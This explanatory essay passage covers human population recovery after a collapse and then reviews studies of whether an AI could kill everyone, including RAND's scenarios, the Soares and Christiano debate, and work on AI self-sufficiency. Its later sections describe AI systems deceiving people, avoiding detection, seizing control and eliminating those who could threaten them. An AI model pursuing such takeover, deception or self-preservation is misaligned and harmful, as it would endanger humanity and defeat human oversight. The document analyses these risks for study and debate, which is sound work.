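Other estimates go much higher. A rule of thumb in conservation biology is that a population needs 50 breeding individuals to avoid severe inbreeding in the short run and 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long run. Some biologists have proposed doubling both numbers. In 2007 Lochran Traill and colleagues compiled published estimates of the smallest viable population for many species and found a median of about 4,200 individuals. Estimates of the crew needed for a starship that would travel for generations range from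 98 people, in a 2018 paper by Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi, to the roughly 40,000 that the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended in 2014.

These numbers differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions and different standards for survival. The crew of 98 is enough only if everyone follows strict rules about who may have children with whom. Smith allowed for a disaster on the way. Some studies require a 90% chance of lasting a century, and others a 99% chance of lasting forty generations. The 50 and 500 are also *effective* population sizes, which measure how fast a population loses genetic variety. A real population usually has to be several times larger than these figures to keep as much variety.

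A group smaller than the minimum could still survive. Rodriguez points out that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from a population of some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew quickly. The mammoths of Wrangel Island, off Siberia, descended from at most about eight animals, according to a 2024 study of their genomes, and lasted another 6,000 years. A failed harvest or an epidemic would probably threaten a small group of people more urgently than inbreeding.

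Small groups could also merge. Rodriguez calculates that if 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. The calculation ignores seas and mountains and assumes that the bands want to meet. After a plague they might avoid strangers for years, though she doubts that thousands of groups would all do so for a generation.

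Some people take comfort in evidence that humanity's ancestors once came close to extinction and recovered. In 2023, Wangjie Hu and colleagues analysed the genomes of more than 3,000 living people. They concluded that the ancestral population had shrunk to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for about 117,000 years.

Other geneticists dispute this. Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song argued that the bottleneck is probably an artefact of the statistical method, and Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula found that a history without a severe bottleneck explains the data equally well. The archaeologist Nick Ashton and the palaeontologist Chris Stringer noted that early humans seem to have lived in several parts of the world at the time, so any crash may have affected only the ancestors of people alive today.

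Even if the bottleneck was real, it would show only that a small population can last a very long time. Those ancestors already knew how to live off the land. Survivorship bias also makes the case a poor guide to how often such small populations survive.

### How long regrowth takes

A population growing at a steady annual rate r takes ln(N/N₀)/r years to go from N₀ to N. Going from 800,000 people back to 8 billion is a 10,000-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so this would take about 920 years at 1% a year, about 420 years at 2.2% (the fastest global rate on record), and about 9,200 years at 0.1%.

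In her interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez takes population growth of 2.2% a year as the fast case. Her slow case, for a world of farmers, is a tenfold increase every 240 years, or about 1% a year. Yet the world's farming population grew by less than 0.1% a year on average between AD 1 and 1700. Survivors might do much better because they would have plenty of land. The population of Britain's American colonies doubled about every 25 years, largely through births, without antibiotics or vaccines for most diseases. Survivors who remembered that germs cause disease could also save many children with soap, latrines, clean water and a mixture of sugar and salt.

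One of Rodriguez's readers raised the opposite worry, that people would have too few children. In more than half of the world's countries, women now have fewer children than are needed to replace the parents' generation, and no population can recover at that rate. Living on farms without contraception might raise birth rates, but nobody knows how survivors would respond.

The formula also works only if everyone has food. Rodriguez cites an estimate that farming without modern industry could support at most about 3 billion people, and even that would take very advanced traditional methods. Growing at 1% a year, a population of 800,000 would reach that limit after about 820 years, and it could grow beyond it only if it had rebuilt industry.

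### Skills and books

Recovery depends on more than the number of survivors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it. A society could stay poor for centuries and still recover, and it wouldn't have to recreate today's institutions. People could also rebuild farms and towns but never govern themselves again, for instance if an AI kept control.

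Between 2019 and 2020 Rodriguez drafted a second study, on whether a collapse could lead to permanent stagnation. She later published it with a warning that parts were probably wrong. It relies heavily on Dartnell's book for its account of what survivors could make.

Knowledge would be at risk because much of it isn't written down, and no single engineer knows how to run a whole power grid. Skills can also fade in small groups. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, but in a large group a few surpass the teacher, which makes up for the loss. A small group may have no such pupil, so the skill can get worse with each generation. The people of the Torres Islands, in Vanuatu, lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave.

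Unlike the islanders, survivors would have books. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books in a dry climate can last for centuries. But much recent technical knowledge exists only in digital form, on drives that would fail within decades and be unreadable without electricity. A library would be more useful for basic medicine, farming and chemistry than for making computer chips.

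People can make some preparations for rebuilding before a collapse. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that collapse and recover repeatedly, using one number for the share of knowledge, technology and resources that survives a collapse and another for the delay before rebuilding. It treats both as improvable in advance, through "recovery kits" of essential knowledge and stores such as the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic, which holds more than a million seed samples. When the Syrian war cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew duplicates from Svalbard and grew new stocks in Lebanon and Morocco. But they had aircraft and working institutions, and survivors of a global collapse might be unable to reach Svalbard.

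### Coal and scrap metal

The first industrial societies dug coal and rich ores from near the surface, and much of those deposits is gone. In 1964 the astronomer Fred Hoyle argued that a species gets only one chance at high technology, because the first attempt uses up the coal, oil and best ores.

His point about ores is the weaker one, because the metal already mined is still here. The world has roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel in use, or nearly 40,000 tonnes for each of 800,000 survivors. Much of it would rust, but rust can be smelted like other iron ores. Scrap would also save survivors from having to reinvent some parts. Craftsmen took two or three centuries to perfect the precision screw, which a machine shop needs to make accurate parts, including more screws, but survivors could take one from an abandoned lathe. In the 1980s a machinist built a metalworking shop from clay, sand,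 charcoal and scrap.

Energy is harder to replace. Rodriguez thinks enough coal remains within reach, and gives the example of North Antelope Rochelle, an open-pit mine in Wyoming that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as Great Britain did in 1850. But today's miners use giant machines to remove the rock and soil above the coal. Survivors with picks would depend on seams that earlier miners had left exposed, and some of the pits where those seams lie would flood.

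Charcoal can replace coal in many uses, and some Brazilian ironworks still run on it, but growing the wood takes a lot of land. If a hectare of woodland yields three tonnes of dry wood a year, matching the energy in Britain's coal output of 1850 would take a woodland larger than Great Britain. The land requirement would matter little to a few million people with a continent to themselves, but it would matter more as their numbers grew and they needed the same land for food, unless they had water, wind or solar power by then.

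Dartnell concluded in a 2015 essay that industrialising without coal would be very difficult, though perhaps not impossible. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks recovery is likely, but gives survivors' possible need for easily reached coal as one reason to leave it in the ground. A second or third collapse would be more dangerous than the first, because each recovery would use up some of what the next one needed.

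### Whether industry would arise again

After the last ice age ended, farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, so people would probably take it up again in a stable climate. The industrial revolution happened only once, in Britain, and then spread too quickly for anyone to learn whether another country would have industrialized independently.

Historians disagree about how much the Industrial Revolution depended on luck. Some believe that growing markets were enough, and that industrialization could have begun earlier in Rome or in Song dynasty China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines 900 years ago. Others think it took an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention.

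Rodriguez quantified this uncertainty by assuming that a farming society has the same small chance of industrialising every year. In her main case the average wait is 10,000 years, with a 5% chance that it is under 500 and a 5% chance that it is over 30,000. In her pessimistic case the average is 90,000 years, which would give industry only about a 10% chance of appearing as early as it did.

She then estimated how much faster or slower things would go the second time.

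| Factor | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, minus depleted resources | × 0.5–1.5 |
| Knowledge from books and artefacts | × 1.1–2 |
| Faster population growth | × 1.1–3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | × 5–10 |
| Hostility to technology | × 0.9–1 |
| All together | × 3–90 |

This shortens the average wait to between 100 and 3,700 years in the main case, and between 1,000 and 33,000 years in the pessimistic one. Most of the reduction comes from the row for institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without that row, survivors would industrialise between half as fast and nine times as fast as before, and the average wait in the main case would be roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

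To estimate the odds of recovery, Rodriguez compared these times with the risk of natural extinction. If that risk is 1 in 870,000 a year, the upper limit from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, humanity has a 97 to 99.99% chance of recovering first. If it is 1 in 14,000, a looser limit based only on the record of *Homo sapiens*, the chance in the pessimistic case is 32 to 93%. Neither rate includes war or engineered disease, which a society would face again as it regained the technology for them.

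The high odds also result partly from the model's assumption that the chance of industrialising is the same every year. Under that assumption, people will industrialise eventually if they last long enough. This excludes the possibility Hoyle raised, that something essential might be missing for good.

Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's work, MacAskill advised on it, and she also drew on the research of Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, so their hopeful views are not independent. Luke Kemp is more pessimistic in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse. When ancient states fell, he argues, many of their subjects could return to farming or foraging, and some lived better than before. Most people today depend on global supply systems and could not do the same, and a modern collapse might involve nuclear weapons and severe warming.

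By the time Rodriguez published the draft, she had moved slightly toward his view. She thought stagnation somewhat more likely than she had while writing it, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Survivors could have seeds, tools and books but lack the stable climate in which farming began.

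## Scenario studies of whether an AI could kill everyone

Researchers study whether an AI could kill everyone by writing scenarios, because no AI has ever tried to and they have no death tolls to compare or measurements to put into a simulation. They suppose that an AI has this goal, choose the means it might use, and work out what would stop it. One of the most detailed public attempts is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at RAND in May 2025.

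### RAND's three routes

Michael Vermeer described the project for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. A single convincing scenario would refute this, so they looked for one in which nuclear war, disease or climate change left no survivors.

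The scenario studies examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, so people who disagree about an AI's motives can still use the results. But estimating the probability of extinction from them also requires some view of those motives.

The team concluded that nuclear weapons would not kill everyone, even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The team also argued that the fires would produce less soot than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The famine simulations are more direct evidence that some people would survive.

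Disease was a more serious threat. The team thought that someone could probably design a pathogen that would kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could help it spread around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them or kill them in another way. Vermeer's article calls this a plausible extinction threat. But according to passages from the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, and could not rule it out.

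The team also found that ordinary climate change would be unlikely to kill everyone, because people could move to cooler places, even to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer. The team concluded that deliberately releasing enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. They called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, though they were unsure what an AI would contribute to such a release.

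Anyone attempting this would have to hide industrial production for years, and something similar has happened on a smaller scale. In 2018, scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas were rising again. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The monitoring worked, but the increase had begun about five years before the scientists reported it.

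The RAND team also considered combined attacks, in which a less deadly disease could still lead to extinction if a second attack killed the survivors.

### Four capabilities

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough;
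4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

A person could give an AI the objective of killing everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' fears into two kinds, that people will use very powerful AI as a weapon and that they will lose control of it. Either could lead to an AI with that objective.

An AI with only the first three capabilities might still kill billions of people. The fourth matters most for killing everyone rather than most people. Killing the survivors of the first attack would take further action after society collapsed, but the collapse would also stop the supply of electricity and spare parts. In the disease scenario, the RAND team expected the infrastructure that AI now depends on to shut down once enough people had died.

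An AI that relied on human workers would grow weaker as it killed them, so its attack would be self-limiting, like a disease that runs out of hosts. An AI that could maintain itself would be more like a pathogen with a non-human reservoir, because its power to kill would not depend on how many people were left.

This reasoning fits disease better than extreme warming. Gases already in the atmosphere would keep heating the planet for centuries even if the AI that released them stopped working in the first year. The AI would need to act again only against people in shelters that could withstand the heat.

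### Control before killing

In June 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that warns the public about threats to human survival, published a reply called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that conquerors usually take power by showing enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, not by killing everyone. An AI could do the same, and once in control it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It might not need robots at first, since it could hire or deceive people. In the article's comments, a defender of the argument wrote that an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plan.

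The Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The country had 9 million inhabitants, so the bombing killed about one in every 7,800.

The Dutch surrendered partly because of the bombing, but also because German troops had been fighting their way into the country for four days and the Dutch commander faced a threat to bomb Utrecht. Even so, the fighting and bombing killed roughly 5,000 Dutch soldiers and civilians in total, less than 0.1% of the population. The campaign therefore supports the claim that a conqueror can take a country by killing very few of its people.

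The example is less useful for judging whether control would last. The Dutch government escaped to London and kept its navy and merchant ships in the war, and Allied armies ended the occupation five years later. Germany lost the Netherlands because it had undefeated enemies elsewhere. An AI could count on unlimited time only if no remaining government, resistance movement or rival AI could overthrow it. People might also fight much harder than the Dutch did if they thought surrender meant death for everyone.

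The occupation supports the Observatory more strongly than the surrender does. From 1942, control of the country let the occupiers use population registers and the help of Dutch officials, police and railways to deport most of its roughly 140,000 Jews. They murdered about 102,000. About a quarter survived, many because others hid them until the occupation ended. If it had lasted for decades, far fewer might have lived.

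A permanent ruler could also kill slowly. A population that shrank by 1% a year would fall from 8 billion to fewer than 1,000 in about 1,600 years, and no single year would look like a massacre. But an AI that had already won would have less to fear from people, so whether it killed them would depend more on its motives than on its weapons.

Some of RAND's later work examines the loss of control itself. Alvin Moon, one of the three researchers behind the extinction report, has worked with Benjamin Boudreaux on a model of how AI could gradually erode people's ability to set and pursue their own goals. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that this might happen without any dramatic moment. People could keep handing over decisions because it felt convenient, until AI had shaped every option they were choosing between. If he is right, an AI could gain control without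 killing anyone.

RAND has also run exercises about a sudden attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack. Participants played senior American security officials, who had to work out what the attack meant and recommend a response. Such an exercise can reveal what officials would overlook or argue about, but not whether an AI would win, because the organisers decide what the AI does.

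### Routes that nobody has listed

The Observatory also objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear war, disease and climate change. The objection has merit, because the hypothesis was that no extinction scenario exists, and examining three can't establish that. One commenter answered that critics should name a counterexample, since even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools. But critics can't assess a method that nobody has thought of, and failing to name one is only weak evidence that none exists.

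RAND's results are more useful as a list of obstacles. Greater intelligence would not by itself help an AI much in killing everyone with nuclear weapons, because the limits are the number of warheads and the size of the world. The AI would need factories to build more warheads. Intelligence might help a great deal with disease, so RAND's conclusion about disease is less secure.

The RAND team also concluded that none of their scenarios could cause extinction by accident. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a scenario in which extinction might happen without anyone intending it. Robots take over nearly all paid work and become the main producers and buyers of goods. Some gain legal rights and political office. Farmland earns more from solar panels than from crops, and people no longer have the money or votes to keep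 the land in crops, so most of those who remain starve.

The robots in this story have no plan to kill everyone, and they don't need to hide anything because they already hold power. They would therefore not need the first and third of Vermeer's four capabilities. His list describes what an AI would need to attack people who can still stop it, and the requirements would be different once people had lost that ability.

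Critch and Tsimerman sort such disasters by who, if anyone, intends to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of people, or an AI. They use "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, so the term covers both extinction and catastrophes that leave some survivors. Their story about states ends with a war between automated armies that kills almost everyone, and their story about companies ends with most people dead. They describe the killing of the last survivors only in the story about an AI that intends it.

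In that story, two AI systems seize power with the help of human allies and win a war in which much of humanity dies. They keep the survivors comfortable while robots build an economy that can run without people. They use the remaining humans and the rest of the living world as raw material only after that economy is in place. Critch and Tsimerman, like the Observatory, therefore put control before extermination, and they place self-sufficiency between the two.

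These stories describe what could happen without estimating how likely it is. Adding detail can make a story seem more likely, even though each detail is another thing that has to come true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* proposes requiring separate evidence for each step: the first failure, the spread of harm, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the failure to recover. For example, evidence that an AI could seize control would not show that it could keep running after everyone had died.

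### Killing the people who keep the power on

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined that last step in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky had written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replied that if everyone died at once in a society like today's, the AI would probably lose too.

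Data centres get their electricity from a grid that people run and repair. The chips need replacing after about five to seven years. Making the most advanced ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each stage, in different parts of the world. Engineers carry much of the knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship.

AI Impacts considers four objections to this argument. An AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but it could not be sure of its skills without practice. Robots as dexterous as people would not solve this, since most people can't make a computer chip. The AI might practise beforehand, but people would more easily notice it making semiconductors than notice a change in its goals. It might force or persuade the workers to help until it had learned their skills, but it would have to do this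 with many people in many countries. Finally, the argument fails if the AI does not care about its own survival, although AI Impacts thinks that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power.

The reply about practice looks the weakest, because the practice might not have to be secret. Companies already want machines to make chips and run power stations. If an AI's owners paid for it to learn these jobs, its progress would not alarm anyone.

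A critic of the essay complained that it does not try to solve the problem from the AI's side. An AI might start very small and without the grid, for instance with one chip, a solar panel and two robots that collected more chips and panels from abandoned buildings. Sceptics reply that the first AI systems capable of all this would probably need much more computing power, and that the grid could fail within days.

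Leftover chips could last a small AI population a long time, just as leftover tins of food could feed a small group of people. Suppose, for illustration, that the world held 10 million suitable chips and the AI ran 10,000 at a time, each for six years. The supply would last 6,000 years if chips in storage did not decay. Batteries and robot joints would wear out much sooner. An AI whose robots spent their time looking for spare parts might survive for years without being able to search the world for people.

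### How close machines are to managing alone

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) turned this dependence into something people can forecast. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. It would need robots to repair power lines and buildings, mine raw materials, make chips and build more robots. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, wrote in January 2026 that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

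The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees with Cotra, and they compared their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk.

| Question | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When could AI do without people? | More likely than not within 10 years | About 50 years as a middle estimate, with under a 10% chance within 20 |
| What holds back humanoid robots? | More likely their software than their bodies | Clumsy hands, high costs and frequent repairs |
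| Could AI learn the unwritten skills of chip-making? | Yes, by training on the job or by experiment | Perhaps, but restarting chip factories without their staff might take decades |
| Who would do the last 1% of the work? | General-purpose robots | People, for a long time |

About 4.7 million industrial robots were in use at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of them do specialised jobs in places people have set up for them. Robots with arms and legs could in principle do a wider range of work, but so far they are not very useful. As Cotra understands it, manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of these robots with arms and legs.

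Both think a steady trend in production would be informative. If manufacturers built 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would have built about 10 million after ten years. How long each robot lasts matters just as much. With output of 10 million a year, 100 million robots would be working at once if each lasted ten years, but only about 190,000 if each lasted a week.

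Lee's doubts come partly from watching simpler machines. Six years before the interview, he wrote that pavement delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Their maker is far bigger now, but the robots are still not everywhere, though he knows of no technical breakthrough they lacked. Waymo's driverless cars could handle 99% of situations about ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take. The cars now work, and Cotra thinks software had held them back, so she expects robots to improve quickly as AI does.

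She also thinks very capable AI might do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory work on tiny self-copying machines, which would be partly biological and more efficient than machines made of steel and plastic. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he suspects the machines would take decades to develop. Nobody has built any, so there is little evidence for either view.

Their disagreement about the last 1% of the work matters most for extinction. Lee expects companies to buy machines that do 95 to 99% of a job and to pay a person to do the rest, such as fixing a jammed machine or carrying parts to it. This would make companies highly productive, but the AI still could not run without people. Cotra expects AI companies and chip factories to automate whatever they can, because doing so would let them expand faster. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of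 years once the technology was good enough.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, making it about a thousand times larger in ten years. The calculation assumes full automation, so it doesn't show when, or whether, that will happen.

Cotra thinks an AI could take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical work. To kill everyone, it would also need to be self-sufficient. She guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, but she knows of no detailed count.

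In principle, even that dependence would protect only a small part of humanity, since an AI that needed 40 million workers could do without the other 99.5% of people. In practice, those workers need farmers, doctors and teachers. They also live among everyone else in many countries, so a pandemic or a war would be unlikely to spare them. Lee adds that some of them have to be in particular places, such as a mine in Chile.

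The number of workers an AI needs also matters because workers could refuse to cooperate. An AI could not easily watch or replace tens of millions of them. If it needed only a few thousand, it might coerce them or find enough volunteers.

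## Arguments about whether an AI would leave survivors able to rebuild

An AI that could run without human workers would have one less reason to keep people alive, but that alone would not give it a reason to kill them. Writers who expect it to kill everyone describe two ways this might happen. In *pursuit*, the AI kills people because of what they might do to it. In *displacement*, it takes no interest in people, who die because it uses up the land, sunlight or cool air they need.

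Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues for both. He presented it as a collection of basic points, not as new work. It assumes an AI far more capable than people and completely indifferent to them. His critics mostly accept that such an AI would be deadly, but they doubt that an AI would be completely indifferent.

### Pursuit

People who had built one *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, might build another. Soares thinks people might be unable to threaten the first one by themselves, but a second one could cause it real trouble. He thinks killing people would be easier for the AI than making every factory and computer safe from whatever they built next. He doubts that it would only watch them, because clever people would keep looking for ways around the surveillance.

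Carl Shulman, who also writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied under the post that surveillance would take few resources, because an AI society could keep several superintelligent guards for each person using an amount of energy that is not large compared with what people's bodies use. A body runs on about 100 watts. Even if guarding each person took ten times that, guarding 8 billion people would take 8 trillion watts, less than half the power the world uses today.

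Pursuit is also a better explanation for an attack on an intact society than for the killing of the last survivors. Rodriguez estimates that survivors would need at least a century to industrialise again, so a few bands of farmers could not build a rival AI any time soon. The first AI might kill them anyway, because doing so would take little effort and remove the risk that their descendants would threaten it, or it might just check on them every few decades.

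An AI has the strongest motive to pursue every survivor if it is only a little more powerful than humanity and can't be sure of winning. But an AI like that is also more likely to depend on people for its electricity and chips. Pursuing every survivor therefore makes the most sense when machines can maintain themselves but people could still threaten them.

### Displacement

In a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, some participants argued that an AI would have no need to hunt small groups in remote places, because they would pose no threat. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* answers that an AI could kill these groups without looking for them, as a side effect of how it uses the Earth. It might cover the surface with data centres and factories, scorch it with their waste heat, cool it almost to absolute zero so that computers run more efficiently, or take the planet apart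 for raw materials.

Soares first argues that an AI could burn living things as fuel. By a rough estimate, everything alive on Earth holds only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 50 microseconds. But he says an indifferent AI would take the Sun's energy and burn the forests too, as long as the forests yielded more energy than it took to collect them. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a *Dyson sphere*, the Earth would freeze.

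Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe, is Soares's most detailed critic. In a comment on the post, he wrote that it was more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrial growth would ruin the climate.

The world uses about 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, or about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Binder calculated that a fully automated economy could grow a thousandfold in ten years. If energy use grew as fast as output, waste heat would reach about 40 watts per square metre, on top of the 240 that the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The total would be close to Goldblatt and colleagues' limit of 282 watts for a runaway greenhouse. The heat would endanger people well before then, because even a hundredfold increase would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide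 in the air.

An AI might avoid this by using energy more efficiently or moving its industry into space. Solar panels on the ground would also add much less heat than reactors, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. The calculation shows only that an industry growing this fast could make the Earth uninhabitable within a decade or so, even if the AI didn't intend it.

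After the Black Death, about three people shared land that had supported five, so each survivor had more of it. If an AI's expanding industry displaced people, the land left for each person would shrink, even if nobody was trying to kill them. Suppose that industry covers a million hectares and doubles in area every year. It would cover all 13 billion hectares of ice-free land in less than 14 years, and half of that land would still be free one year before the end.

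Each person's risk of death could follow the same curve. If it started at 1 in 1,000 per year and doubled every year, the expected number of survivors out of 8 billion would fall below one after about 14 years. If it doubled every ten years, that would take about 106 years. A shelter protects people from smoke or infection because they can wait for conditions outside to improve, but if the risk kept rising, conditions would be worse when they came out.

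### Whether people would have anything to trade

An indifferent AI might still keep people who were useful to it. Soares compares them to horses after the invention of the car. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. He points out that the horses that no longer have an economic use are still around because some people like them.

Some economists like to answer worries about being outcompeted by citing *comparative advantage*, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, gives an example in which trading hot dogs and buns cuts the stronger country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the weaker country's from 50 to 45. But the principle assumes that both countries go on existing. It does not guarantee that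 the weaker one can earn enough to live on, or that the stronger one gains more by trading than by taking the weaker one's land. Yudkowsky cites the European seizure of the Americas as a historical example.

An AI would therefore keep people for economic reasons only if they produced more for it than it could produce itself with the land and energy they use. That might be true for a while, but it seems unlikely to stay true if the AI could build machines to do any human job.

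### What it would cost to spare people

Yudkowsky calculates that an AI would give up about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's output by leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for sunlight to reach the Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford to send the money, but that does not mean he would. Similarly, an AI would need some reason to leave the gap, even though it would lose very little energy.

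Christiano also starts from how little an AI would lose by sparing people, but he is more hopeful. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its total resources. Most of the loss from sparing people would come from delay, since the AI would have to expand more carefully to keep the Earth livable. He thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

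Delay reduces how much of the universe a spacecraft from Earth could reach, because the universe is expanding and carrying distant galaxies out of range. Toby Ord has estimated that the reachable part shrinks by roughly one part in 5 billion each year, so a month's delay would reduce it by about one part in 60 billion.

Christiano argues that if sparing humanity took only a trillionth of an AI's resources, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than those resources. The world produces roughly $100 trillion of goods and services a year, and a trillionth of that is $100. Humanity would spend far more than $100 a year to protect the environment, to avoid killing strangers, or even to respect gods that most people are fairly sure don't exist. He adds that minds tend to have messy preferences, and that he knows of no intelligent system that would reliably not care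 at all. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, which he considered unacceptably high.

He also thinks people are more likely to die for reasons other than an indifferent AI taking resources. He considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason, because a delay that barely affects AIs as a whole can set one competitor back a great deal. Suppose two AIs of equal size both double their industry every year, and they eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one of them loses a month by protecting people, its share falls from 50% to 48.6%, a loss about 14 million times as large as a billionth of the total. In a war, it might lose everything because of the same delay.

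Christiano expects weak AIs to be dangerous. They might carry out threats to make people back down, or kill people because they had no other way to be sure of winning. An AI could also have an unusual goal, such as turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or it might not like people very much. A small amount of goodwill would do little to protect people in any of these cases.

### Whether a little concern would be enough

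Soares answers that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole *alignment problem* of giving AI the goals its makers intend. On this view, the hard part is getting the AI to value the right thing, which is no easier if the AI needs to value it only slightly.

Soares and Yudkowsky argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, two of their central claims are that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

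Another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, supposes for the sake of argument that an AI devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish, and so destroy humanity as soon as someone wished for it. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. The page also argues that the AI's other preferences would distort its concern for humans. People who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change it.

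In a 2025 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares explained why he expects AIs to have strange goals. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but people acquired a liking for sex and sweet food, and later invented contraception and biscuits. Someone watching early humans could not have told whether they cared about reproduction itself or about things that usually led to it. Similarly, he argues, a helpful chatbot could either care about people or have other drives that mostly make it helpful for now.

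The comparison with natural selection supports the claim that training can produce goals its designers did not intend, but it is weaker support for complete indifference. People use contraception, but most still want children and many love the ones they have, so natural selection partly produced the goal it was "training" for. It is also a single example, and nobody knows whether training an AI leaves similar traces.

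Much also depends on the form that slight concern takes. Suppose an AI divides its resources between its main project, x, and the welfare of people, y, and gives people a weight w of one in a billion. If it maximises

(1 − w) log x + w log y

then each extra unit of resources matters less to it than the one before, and it spends exactly a billionth of what it has on people. If it maximises

(1 − w)x + wy

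it spends nothing on them, because every unit does more for its main project. By one count, 4 billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth of them is four galaxies. An AI of the logarithmic kind would scarcely notice the loss, while one of the linear kind would see four galaxies wasted.

People do not behave like pure maximisers. Most would refuse to wipe out a village for money, however profitable its land might be. An AI trained on human writing might pick up a similar restraint, but it might also lose it as it rebuilt itself. Experiments on today's systems cannot settle which outcome is more likely for an AI that could ignore everyone without risk to itself.

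Soares and Christiano also mean somewhat different things by survival. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expects it to make an improved copy of humanity, and he counts that as killing people. He concedes that an AI might keep stored minds to sell to aliens, or leave humanity a small future on an asteroid. He had given these outcomes little thought because he regards the loss of nearly everything else as the real disaster.

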